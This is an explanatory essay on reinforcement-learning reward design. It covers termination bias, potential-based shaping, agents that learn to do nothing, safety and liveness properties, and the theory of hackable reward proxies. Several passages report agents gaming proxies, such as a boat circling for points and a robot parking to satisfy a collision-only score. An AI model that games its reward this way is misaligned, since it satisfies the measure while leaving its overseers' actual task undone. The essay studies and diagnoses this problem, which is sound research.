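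The success of the positive formula conflicts less with the results of Kostrikov and colleagues than Wang suggests, since they had said that this formula suits tasks in which survival counts. Wang's other tasks offer a better test of the theory. Two of them, a running robot called HalfCheetah and a reaching arm called Reacher, always run to the time limit in their standard versions. The choice of formula hardly affected the scores on these two tasks. All eight formulas scored between 1.08 and 1.11 on HalfCheetah and between 0.88 and 0.93 on Reacher, although one formula's reward was never more than −1 per step and another's was never less than +1. The theory predicts this because adding a constant to the reward at each step changes the total by the same amount for every policy when episodes have a fixed length.

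### Testing for the bias directly

A poor score in a robot simulation could have many causes, so *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to two small tests, each with three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states until time runs out, or step into the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one test, so the best policy is to keep going, and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to leave at once. An algorithm that has learned properly from an expert should pass both.

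Freire and colleagues tried three published implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning. Two of them matched the expert when the right policy was to keep going and did worse than random when it was to leave. The third did the reverse. A researcher who tested only one implementation on a single task might have concluded that the algorithm was excellent or useless, depending on whether that implementation's bias suited the task. They warn that such biases can seriously distort comparisons wherever episodes vary in length.

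The bias also appears in hand-written rewards. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) studies a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Each step adds a penalty for the pendulum's lean and another for using the motor. The controller has a single adjustable number $\theta$, which sets how hard the motor pushes for a given lean, so one plot can show the average penalty for every possible controller. The best value was about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum gently back towards the vertical.

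They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees). This created a new local optimum at $\theta = 0.5$, where the motor pushes the pendulum further in the direction it is already falling. The pendulum soon crosses the limit, which ends the episode and stops the cost from accumulating. A learner that started near this optimum could get stuck there. Adding either a bonus for each step before the end or an extra penalty for ending early removed it.

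When Hämäläinen and colleagues replaced the costs with rewards that were never negative, ending episodes early made the problem easier, because it removed another false optimum in which the pendulum hangs down and the motor does nothing. They suggest this combination as a good default for controlling movement, though they also found that the version with positive rewards could be slower to optimise. The advice suits balancing, where the task is to last longer, but it would give the delivery robot the survival bonus that kept it parked.

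### A simulator that is cheapest when nobody calls it

This problem can also arise outside robotics. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (Bakker, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent meant to help find good engineering designs, such as the best position for an antenna in a room, without running a slow simulator more often than necessary. At each step, the agent either calls the simulator or uses a fast neural-network approximation of it. An episode succeeds when the design reaches a target quality. It fails after 1,000 steps or when the agent has used all its simulator calls (50 in most experiments).

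The obvious reward is −1 for each call and 0 otherwise. Bakker and colleagues noticed that an agent could then achieve the maximum return of zero by never calling the simulator, even if it never found a good design. They don't describe an agent that did this. They saw the problem in the arithmetic and added a penalty for failure. If the budget is $L$ calls and the agent has made $l$ of them when the episode fails, the penalty is $(L-l)+1$, which gives a total return of

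$$-l - (L-l) - 1 = -L-1.$$

With a budget of 50, every failed episode returns −51, whether the agent called the simulator 50 times or not at all. A successful episode returns at least −50, so success always beats failure, and among successful episodes the one with the fewest calls is best. On the antenna task, the trained agents needed seven or eight calls on average, compared with 23 for an earlier method.

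The fix works because Bakker and colleagues did not discount future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 51-point penalty after 1,000 steps would count for about 0.002 points at the start, so an agent that never called the simulator would again have an almost perfect score.

### Waiting until the last moment

Discounting can also make an agent delay a task it will eventually do. That is why the legged robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* stood still until late in its six-second episodes and then ran toward its target.

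Suppose the delivery robot gets its 10 points at step 200 if it is at the customer's door by then, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it leaves at once, the penalties for its ten moves total about 0.96 points after discounting. If it waits for 190 steps and then goes, they total about 0.14. The delivery reward arrives at the same time in both cases, so waiting gives a higher return. Without discounting, both schedules would give the same return.

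If the robot instead gets its reward on arrival, as in the earlier example, with the 10% crash risk and a penalty of 50, an attempt that starts immediately is worth about 2.7 points with the same discount factor. An attempt that starts after 190 steps is worth only about 0.4, because waiting delays the reward as well as the penalties. At a crash penalty of 100, the attempt has a negative value, and every step of delay brings that value closer to zero, so the best policy is never to set out. Discounting therefore favours starting immediately when an attempt has a positive value and putting it off when the value is negative.

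### Shaping that does not change the ranking

The circling bicycle showed that shaping rewards can create a new way to score without doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which shaping rewards are safe. The designer first chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

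$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding a shaping reward of this form to the original reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Conversely, any other shaping reward that depends on the transition between states will change which policy is best in at least one task.

The proof of the first part comes down to a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount. After $T$ steps, only the two ends are left:

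$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In a task that never ends, if $\gamma < 1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.

This can look wrong at first, because potential-based shaping may pay an agent for standing still. Let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the goal, let $\gamma$ be 0.95, and put the robot 8 metres away. A step that leaves it where it is earns

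$$0.95 \times (-8) - (-8) = 0.4.$$

A robot that never moves earns a shaping reward of 0.4 at every step, for a discounted sum of 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. A robot that walks straight to the goal at a metre per step earns 1.35 for its first step, slightly less for each later one and 1 for the last, which also gives a discounted sum of 8. Every other policy has the same sum, even one that starts by walking away and loses 0.55 on its first step. The walking robot gets its 8 points sooner, which can help a learner discover that walking is a good idea, but the shaping rewards give no policy an overall advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for loops, where individual steps may earn positive shaping rewards but no loop gains an advantage relative to the original objective.

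Under the theorem, potential-based shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so it cannot make driving the best policy for a robot whose original reward favours parking. When the crash penalty is 100 and the crash risk can't go below 10%, the engineer has to change the original reward. Potential-based shaping can help only if the original reward already favours the task and the agent has failed to learn it.

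### What endings do to the guarantee

Most training episodes end, so the term $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish by itself. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping normally cancels each state's potential on the following step, but the last state has no following step. The usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

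Shaping can bring back the survival bonus if the designer forgets to set the potential to zero where the episode ends. Suppose the designer subtracts 20 from the potential in every state, so that it is −20 at the goal and −28 at the start. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change the ranking of policies. But it raises the shaping reward on every step by $(1 - 0.95) \times 20 = 1$ point, and a robot that reaches the goal stops collecting that point. A robot that arrives after eight steps earns about 13.3 fewer points in discounted shaping rewards than one that idles at the start forever. A delivery reward of 10 on the eighth step is worth only about 7 after discounting, so the robot does better to stay where it is.

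Setting the goal's potential to zero corrects this. The robot then gets 21 points of shaping reward for its last step, and its discounted total is 28, the same as for a robot that never moves. The potential must also be zero at bad endings, such as crashes. With the original potential, a robot that crashes on its first step, 8 metres from the goal, then gets 8 points of shaping reward at once, but the crash is no more attractive than before because every other policy also gets 8 in total.

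A time limit also ends the episode, and it can do so in any state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that, with a limit of $H$ steps, shaping changes the return by $\gamma^{H}\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$. The last state depends on the policy, so a policy that maximises the shaped return may not maximise the original one. With a limit of 20 steps, the robot that stands still 8 metres away collects about 5.1 points instead of 8. A robot that ends up next to the goal collects more, so in this case the error favours moving towards the goal.

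Standing still can earn more shaping reward than setting out along the correct route if the episodes are too short for the robot to finish the journey and it gets no other reward. Suppose a wall blocks the direct path, and the robot has to go 12 metres away from the goal to get round it. If time runs out at that point, the robot has about 3.7 points of shaping reward, less than the 5.1 it would have earned by not moving.

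Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that endings like these can change which policy is best, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) recounts. He fixes this by treating the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends, including when the time limit cuts it off. Every policy then gets the same total from shaping, so the policies rank as they did without it.

The remedy makes shaping less effective at speeding up learning. When the only original reward is for reaching the goal, every episode that fails to reach it ends up with the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* therefore leaves the final potentials as they are, which speeds up learning more but no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The safety of this choice depends on the potential. A potential that increases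 along the route the agent should take will favour agents that get further. If the potential first decreases, as it does at the wall, it can favour an agent that never leaves the start.

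## Why do agents settle into inaction when the reward favours the task?

An agent can end up doing nothing even when completing the task would earn far more reward than inaction. Most reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, each towards behaviour that scored better in recent attempts. If every early attempt loses points and none reaches the goal, these steps move the policy towards doing less.

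Take the delivery robot on an ordinary street, with 10 points for a delivery and a penalty of 100 for a crash. Suppose its policy has only two adjustable numbers, the probability $p$ that it sets out at all and the risk $q$ that a trip ends in a crash. Its expected return is

$$J = p\,[10(1-q) - 100q] = p\,(10 - 110q).$$

The best policy is to set out every time and drive well, which returns 8.9 points at a crash risk of 1%. A beginner with a crash risk of 20% averages $-12p$ points, where $p$ is the probability that it sets out, so it can improve its return at once by setting out less often. It can also learn to drive more safely, gaining $1.1p$ points for each percentage point it takes off the crash risk. But as the robot sets out less often, that gain shrinks and it gets less practice. At $p = 0$, skill has no effect on the return, so training no longer improves the robot's driving.

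The outcome depends on whether the robot learns faster to stay at the kerb or to avoid pedestrians. Staying is one simple habit, while avoiding pedestrians takes a lot of practice. If the crash risk falls below about 9% before the robot has stopped setting out, driving earns more reward on average than staying, and training raises $p$ again; otherwise the robot ends up parked.

### A car that has to spend before it earns

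Researchers often study this trap in Continuous Mountain Car, a small simulated task. A car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a flag at the top of one. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. At each step, the agent observes the car's position and velocity and chooses an acceleration $a$ between −1 and 1. The agent loses $0.1a^2$ points per step for the energy it uses and gets 100 points for reaching the flag. An episode usually lasts at most 999 or 1,000 steps.

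A car that never accelerates scores 0, while one that accelerates at full strength for 999 steps without reaching the flag scores −99.9. Failing at half strength scores about −25, and failing at a tenth of full strength scores about −1. So until the car reaches the flag, less effort always scores better. A good policy scores over 90, but small reductions in effort don't lead to one.

An occasional success may not be enough to stop an agent from learning inaction. A car that picks its accelerations at random loses about 33 points in a failed episode. If it reaches the flag once in 50 episodes, the reward adds only 2 points to its average score. The agent has to learn which actions led to that success before the penalty for accelerating trains it to stay still.

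*GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) calls this reward signal deceptive because it can drive the policy in the wrong direction until the agent finds the goal. The paper adds that the best policy uses the smallest accelerations that still get the car to the top. Slightly weaker accelerations miss the flag and lose the 100 points.

### Who gets stuck

Not every learner stops at a local optimum in the reward. De Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud (2016), in *Actor-critic versus direct policy search*, chose Continuous Mountain Car partly because not moving is a strong local optimum, which made it a test of exploration. They ran two algorithms ten times each. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) trains one network, the critic, to predict the return of each action, and a second, the actor, to choose actions with higher predicted returns. The Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy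 (CMA-ES) tries random variations on the current controller and shifts towards the ones that score best. Both learned to reach the flag, and DDPG needed fewer steps of experience.

DDPG did much worse in a study two years later. Colas and colleagues ran two versions 1,000 times each and recorded whether the car reached the flag at least once within 50,000 steps, or about 50 full episodes. The car reached it in 22% of runs with random noise added to its actions and in 42% with noise added to the actor network's parameters instead. The two studies used the same energy penalty, goal reward and discount factor, but their networks differed in size and the actor's learning rate was 100 times higher in the earlier study. Either difference might have affected how often the agent got stuck.

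The mechanism fits how DDPG learns. Before the first success, the critic's data contain only energy penalties, so an accurate critic assigns the highest value to zero acceleration. The actor's output therefore moves towards zero, and a car that accelerates less is less likely to reach the flag by chance. Colas and colleagues also found that DDPG performed poorly without noise, and better with noise that started strong and faded than with constant noise, because the car reached the flag more often with strong early noise.

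Researchers compared DDPG with a goal exploration process, which ignores the reward while it explores. It starts with a few random policies and records what each one does, such as how far the car gets. It then picks random outcomes as targets and makes small changes to whichever stored policy came closest. It reached the flag after about 3,800 steps on average, often while its policies were still random. Finding the flag is therefore easy for an agent that doesn't respond to the energy penalty.

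The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two methods also explore differently. A random policy pushes the car in a consistent way for a whole episode, while noise in individual actions can partly cancel out. But noise in the network's parameters also produces more consistent behaviour, and more than half of the runs that used it still failed to find the flag.

In the same study, the simulated running robot HalfCheetah also loses points for effort (0.1 times the squared size of its action), but it earns points for forward speed at every step. An idle HalfCheetah would score 0, while the two versions of DDPG finished with average scores of 3,596 and 4,961 over 20 runs. An effort penalty does little to stop an agent when a small effort earns a reward immediately. In Mountain Car, the penalty starts immediately, but the reward comes only after a long series of well-timed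 pushes.

### Exploration bonuses and a collection of old policies

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, got stuck more reliably. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) trained it on Continuous Mountain Car in five runs that differed only in their random numbers. PPO quickly learned to do nothing and never learned to do otherwise.

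Agarwal and colleagues also tried PPO with random network distillation, a popular exploration bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent solved the task on some seeds but not others, even though they had tuned the size of the bonus over a wide range. Their own method, PC-PG, found a good policy on all five seeds. It keeps a collection of the policies it has learned and gives a bonus for states and actions that the collection rarely visits. It also starts new attempts from places its old policies can reach, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover the way up the hill each time.

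A second task in the same paper varies how hard the goal is to find without changing its value. The agent first enters one of two chains of $H$ steps. At each step, one of ten actions leads onward and the other nine lead to a dead end that gives no reward for the rest of the episode. Each step onward carries a penalty of $1/H$, so the penalties over a full chain add up to 1 for any $H$. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. Giving up at once therefore returns 0, and the best policy always returns 4.

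PPO found the best policy on all 20 seeds when the chain had two steps, but on none when it had 5, 10 or 15. Success always earned 4 points more than giving up, but the chance of reaching the end by random actions fell from one in a hundred to one in 100,000 or less. Long chains would be hard for PPO even without penalties, so the penalties may not be the only cause of the failures, but Agarwal and colleagues report that the penalties led the agent into the dead ends.

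The exploration bonus helped PPO get past this trap, but with longer chains it found the best policy on only 40% to 55% of the seeds. An agent that reached the end of one chain soon stopped trying the other. PC-PG found the best policy on every seed at every chain length.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2021) tested agents on Mountain Car again in *Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies*, using ten seeds and a much shorter limit of 100 steps. A failed episode could then lose at most 10 points, a tenth of the usual maximum. PPO still did poorly, with or without the bonus, although the shorter episodes also gave it less time to find the flag. PC-PG did well with a small network but became slower and less reliable as the network got deeper. A new method with a different bonus did well at all three depths tested.

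One baseline had no exploration bonus. It kept PC-PG's collection of old policies and replaced any negative reward with zero during exploration, so the car could accelerate without losing points and still got 100 for reaching the flag. This also worked well with the small network, where temporarily hiding the energy penalty and keeping the old policies were enough to get the agent out of inaction. It became less reliable with deeper networks.

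### Robots that learn to stand

Legged robots face the same problem, because their designers add penalties for effort, which protect the motors and save energy. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a controller in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Low penalties on joint torque and speed produced unnatural movements that might not have worked on the real robot, while high penalties produced a robot that stood still. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that when motion is heavily penalised, standing still is already a good local minimum of the total penalty.

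The robot's network also chose target positions for the joints, and Hwangbo and colleagues note that such a policy starts training as a standing controller. This is an advantage, because a robot whose network controls torque directly spends its early training falling over. But the learner then starts close to the null policy and has to move away from it while the penalties push it back.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a smaller robot. Solo12 was supposed to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speed, but it could learn to ignore them and stand still, since this satisfied several penalty terms at once.

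The formulas make it clear why. Solo12 loses points when its feet slip, when it moves a foot without lifting it high enough, when its body tilts or bounces, when its joints leave their starting positions, when its target positions change abruptly and when its motors waste power. A robot standing in its starting pose avoids nearly all of these penalties except the power needed to hold itself up. It also gets part of the reward for following commands, which is proportional to

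$$e^{-\lVert V^{\text{cmd}} - V \rVert^2},$$

where $V^{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded velocity and $V$ the actual one. If the command is to walk forward at 1 metre per second, a robot that doesn't move still gets $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the full reward. Averaged over the full range of commands used in training, standing still earns about 32% of it. Walking badly could easily earn less once the penalties are included.

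A penalty for falling can lead a robot to stop in front of an obstacle for the same reason. If nearly all of its first jumps end in a fall, stopping scores better than jumping, even if a practised jump would score best.

### Raising the penalties gradually

Hwangbo and colleagues solved the problem with a curriculum, a training schedule that starts with an easier version of the task. They multiplied every penalty, except the one for missing the commanded speed, by a factor $k$ that starts low and rises towards 1. After each training iteration $j$, the factor changes according to

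$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}, \qquad k_0 = 0.3.$$

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger, so the factor $k_j = 0.3^{(0.997^j)}$ keeps rising but never passes 1. The robot first learns to move at the commanded speed while the penalty for effort is small, then refines its movements as the penalty grows. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing a starting value low enough to keep the robot from standing still early in training. A designer can check whether the robot is standing still in the first hundred iterations.

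We can apply the same schedule to the delivery robot by multiplying its crash penalty by $k$. Driving then beats parking when the crash risk is below $10/(10 + 100k)$.

| Training iteration | Factor $k$ | Crash risk below which driving pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.41 | 20% |
| 300 | 0.61 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 9.6% |

The beginner, which crashes on 20% of trips, now earns an average of 2 points a trip instead of losing 12, so it keeps driving and gets practice. Its crash risk has to fall faster than the threshold does. If it still crashes on 20% of trips after about 100 iterations, parking becomes the better choice again. On the crowded street, where even a perfectly trained robot crashes that often, the curriculum only delays parking.

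Unlike choosing a smaller penalty, this treatment ends with the penalties at or close to full strength, so the final reward ranks policies nearly as the original did. The finished ANYmal controller followed speed commands more accurately than the best earlier controller and used less torque on average (8.2 newton-metres against 11.7), and a second controller broke the robot's speed record by 25%. The robot evidently kept walking under penalties close to full strength. This doesn't prove that walking scored higher than standing, since walking could be another local optimum that the robot reached because the curriculum led it there.

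The Solo12 experiments come closer to settling this. Aractingi and colleagues raised their penalty factor from 0 to 1 during training and compared the results with training under full penalties from the start, with three runs of each. The curriculum runs ended with a higher average reward and varied less. The other runs kept the penalties low but followed the commanded velocity poorly. Both groups faced the same reward function at the end of training, so the robots trained without the curriculum had missed a policy that would have earned more reward.

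Even with a curriculum, training fails if the reward penalises effort too heavily. Aractingi and colleagues also varied the weight on wasted power. Raising it from 0 to 10 cut the robot's power use from 17.7 to 7.7 watts but increased its average velocity error from 0.08 to 0.20 metres per second. Training failed at weights above 10. Up to that point, the designer can choose the weight based on how much they value saving energy relative to following commands.

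### When a partner does the work

Agents can also become inactive because they share a reward. One agent learns something useful, and the other stops exploring because its clumsy attempts get in the way and lower the team's reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag et al., 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem.

Suppose two delivery robots share a street and each receives the team's total points. Robot A is skilled and earns 9 points per round. Robot B is a beginner that never crashes but delivers only one parcel in five, so it adds 2 points when it goes out. It also blocks the pavement often enough to reduce Robot A's score by 4. The team earns 9 points when Robot B stays parked and 7 when it goes out, so Robot B learns to stay parked, even though two skilled robots that kept out of each other's way would earn 18.

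Robot B would have kept practising if it had been alone, because its attempts earn a net 2 points and parking would earn none. The attempts seem worse than parking only because of their effect on A. The shared reward also makes parking seem better than it is, because B receives 9 points every time it parks, although it did nothing to earn them.

Sunehag and colleagues addressed this by making the network represent the team's expected return as a sum of terms, one for each agent. Each term depends only on what that agent observes and does, and training fits the sum to the shared reward. An agent can then learn how much its own actions contribute without a separate reward.

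### Telling failed learning from a bad reward

To find out why an agent is idle, a designer can compare its return with that of a policy known to do the task, under exactly the same reward:

$$J(\text{working}) > J(\text{idle}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the fault lies in learning.}$$

The working policy can come from any source, such as a handwritten controller, a recording of a person doing the task, or another training method. In Continuous Mountain Car, Feng and colleagues stopped training once a policy scored above 93, and idling scores 0. In the chains that Agarwal and colleagues built, the best policy scores 4 and giving up scores 0. PPO's inactivity in both tasks was therefore a failure of learning, and redesigning the reward would have addressed the wrong problem.

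If the working policy scores lower, the result proves less, because that policy may simply be a poor one. The comparison also has to use the return that the algorithm actually maximises, including the discount factor and the time limit. Suppose a car in Continuous Mountain Car accelerates at full strength throughout and reaches the flag after $n$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is about

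$$100 \times 0.99^{n} - 10\,(1 - 0.99^{n}).$$

With discounting, a run of 100 steps is worth about 30 points, well above idling, but a run of 240 steps is worth slightly less than zero, just below idling. Without discounting, the 240-step run would score 76, so a designer who looked only at that score would conclude that it beats idling, even though the algorithm maximises the discounted score. The reward still favours completing the task quickly, but an agent whose early successes are all slow gets little reason to prefer them to standing still.

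If a policy that does the task earns more reward than an idle one, the designer can start training from it. If the agent keeps doing the task and improves, the original problem was poor exploration, and a curriculum or some demonstrations may be enough to fix it. If it goes back to idling, the updates may be unstable, or the training code may be using a different reward from the one used to compare the policies.

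A reward that favours the task over inaction can still be flawed in other ways. The boat race gave points for hitting targets, so a boat that finished the course and hit some targets on the way would have outscored one that never left the start, but the agent that circled in the lagoon could outscore both.

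## Why does a proxy that ignores task completion select the wrong behaviour?

The boat race at least gave points for something that happens in a race, but some scores leave the task out entirely. For example, a parked delivery robot easily passes the city licence, which counts only collisions. The underlying distinction comes from work on proving that ordinary computer programs are correct.

### Safety and liveness

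*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. One of its safety properties is partial correctness, which requires that a program given the right input never stops with the wrong output. A program that runs forever without producing anything satisfies this requirement. Ruling it out requires a liveness property, in this case that the program eventually stops.

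Lamport's main example has the same gap. One process puts messages into a buffer of limited size, and another takes them out. He proves that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. Both statements would still be true if neither process ever moved a message.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the two ideas exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, and a property $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run, $\alpha$ for any finite beginning and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if

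$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

and a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\;\, \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

A run breaks a safety property at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. However a run begins, it can still continue in a way that satisfies a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. "Deliver the parcel without crashing" combines the safety property "never crash" with the liveness property "eventually deliver", and the licence kept only the safety property.

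By their definition, a run that breaks a safety property does so at a particular moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Suppose the delivery robot has no deadline, so that however long it has been parked, it could still set out and succeed. If staying parked forever broke a safety property that every successful run satisfies, it would do so at some particular moment. But the robot could still make a successful delivery after that moment, and that successful run would also have broken the property, which is a contradiction. The permanently parked robot therefore satisfies every safety property that all successful robots satisfy, and adding more prohibitions of this kind to the licence can't rule it out.

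The argument assumes that nothing else will hit the robot while it stays still. If a lorry is about to back into the robot's parking space, staying put may lead to a collision. The argument also doesn't cover rules that forbid waiting. Under the formal definition, "deliver within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because nothing the robot does after 30 minutes can undo a missed deadline. A parked robot breaks this rule, but so does a robot that delivers the parcel late. Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, although a deadlocked program does nothing.

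Deadlines matter in practice because no finite test can show that a robot has broken a pure liveness property, which requires only that something eventually happens. A training episode of 200 steps can only check whether the parcel arrived by step 200. It therefore helps designers to ask whether the score includes anything that an idle agent would fail.

If the score contains only deductions, an idle agent that avoids them all gets the maximum score of zero. A good agent can at best tie with it and usually scores lower. For example, a skilled delivery robot that crashes on one trip in a hundred and loses 100 points per crash averages −1 per trip, so it ranks below a robot that has never delivered anything.

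### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues provide a general test for disagreements like this. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true return.

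In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner.

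Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point on both the owner's score and the proxy. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, which earns 1.9 points on the owner's score but only 0.9 on the proxy. The two scores therefore rank the policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on linearity. A policy's return is the sum, over all states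 and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action, so it is linear in those frequencies. Each reward therefore ranks policies along a single direction in the space of frequencies. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small adjustment to a policy will raise one return and lower the other.

Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, because the set of nearly optimal policies also contains an open set. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. But for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

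An unhackable proxy can still leave an agent idle. Suppose the delivery robot has only three policies, and the true reward is the original table of 10 points for a delivery and −100 for a crash.

| Policy | True return | Licence score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect driving, no crashes | 10 | 0 |
| Parking | 0 | 0 |
| A beginner's driving, 20% crashes | −12 | −20 |

No two policies are in opposite orders in the two columns, so the pair is unhackable. However, parking and perfect driving have the same licence score, so a robot that learned to park would score perfectly. If we replace the perfect driver with the skilled one, which has a true return of 8.9 and a licence score of −1, parking has the higher licence score but the lower true return, and the pair becomes hackable.

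In the extreme case, a constant reward is unhackable with respect to every true reward but gives an agent no reason to do anything in particular. An unhackable proxy is therefore guaranteed not to lead an agent from better behaviour to worse, but the agent may still not do the task.

Hackability does not show that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no learner would find them. They mention an experimental study in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. This objection is weaker for the parked robot, since the policy that the proxy wrongly ranks higher is also one of the easiest to find.

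The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is less demanding. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives it as a comparison with a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

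Whether parking can count as hacking depends on which driver is the reference. Parking has a true return of 0, which is worse than the skilled driver's 8.9 but better than the beginner's −12. A designer who used the beginner as the reference would not classify parking as hacking, even though the parked robot delivers nothing.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

If a proxy is hackable, we know it can disagree with the true reward, but not what the agent will sacrifice. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase indefinitely. The robot maximizes a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a minimum value.

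Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

If the proxy omits deliveries, which cannot fall below zero, the theorem predicts that the robot will stay parked and make none. Suppose the robot divides a 10-hour day between delivering and waiting for the pavement to clear, and that waiting makes its trips safer. The proxy counts only the hours of waiting. The city values both, with diminishing returns, and we can take the value of a day to be $\sqrt{w} + \sqrt{d}$ for $w$ hours of waiting and $d$ hours of delivering.

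| Hours waiting (the proxy) | Hours delivering | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first, raising the proxy also helps the city, because a robot that waits only two hours a day is too hasty. Beyond five hours a day, more waiting does harm, and beyond eight the city is worse off than it was with the original robot. An engineer who checked the results early would have found that the proxy worked.

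Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two the proxy included, optimising it eventually made the total worse than at the start.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be as large as we like. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of achievable states above any given level of utility has to be compact.) The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The parked robot doesn't meet the second condition, since a robot can't deliver fewer than zero parcels. The city loses only the value of its deliveries, so this theorem about unlimited harm has little bearing on ordinary idle agents.

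The first theorem assumes that the robot optimises completely, whereas a real learner may stop early or get stuck. It also assumes that the robot can always gain on the proxy by sacrificing the omitted attribute. But a collision count can't go below zero, so a robot that has stopped crashing while still making deliveries gains nothing on the proxy by giving them up.

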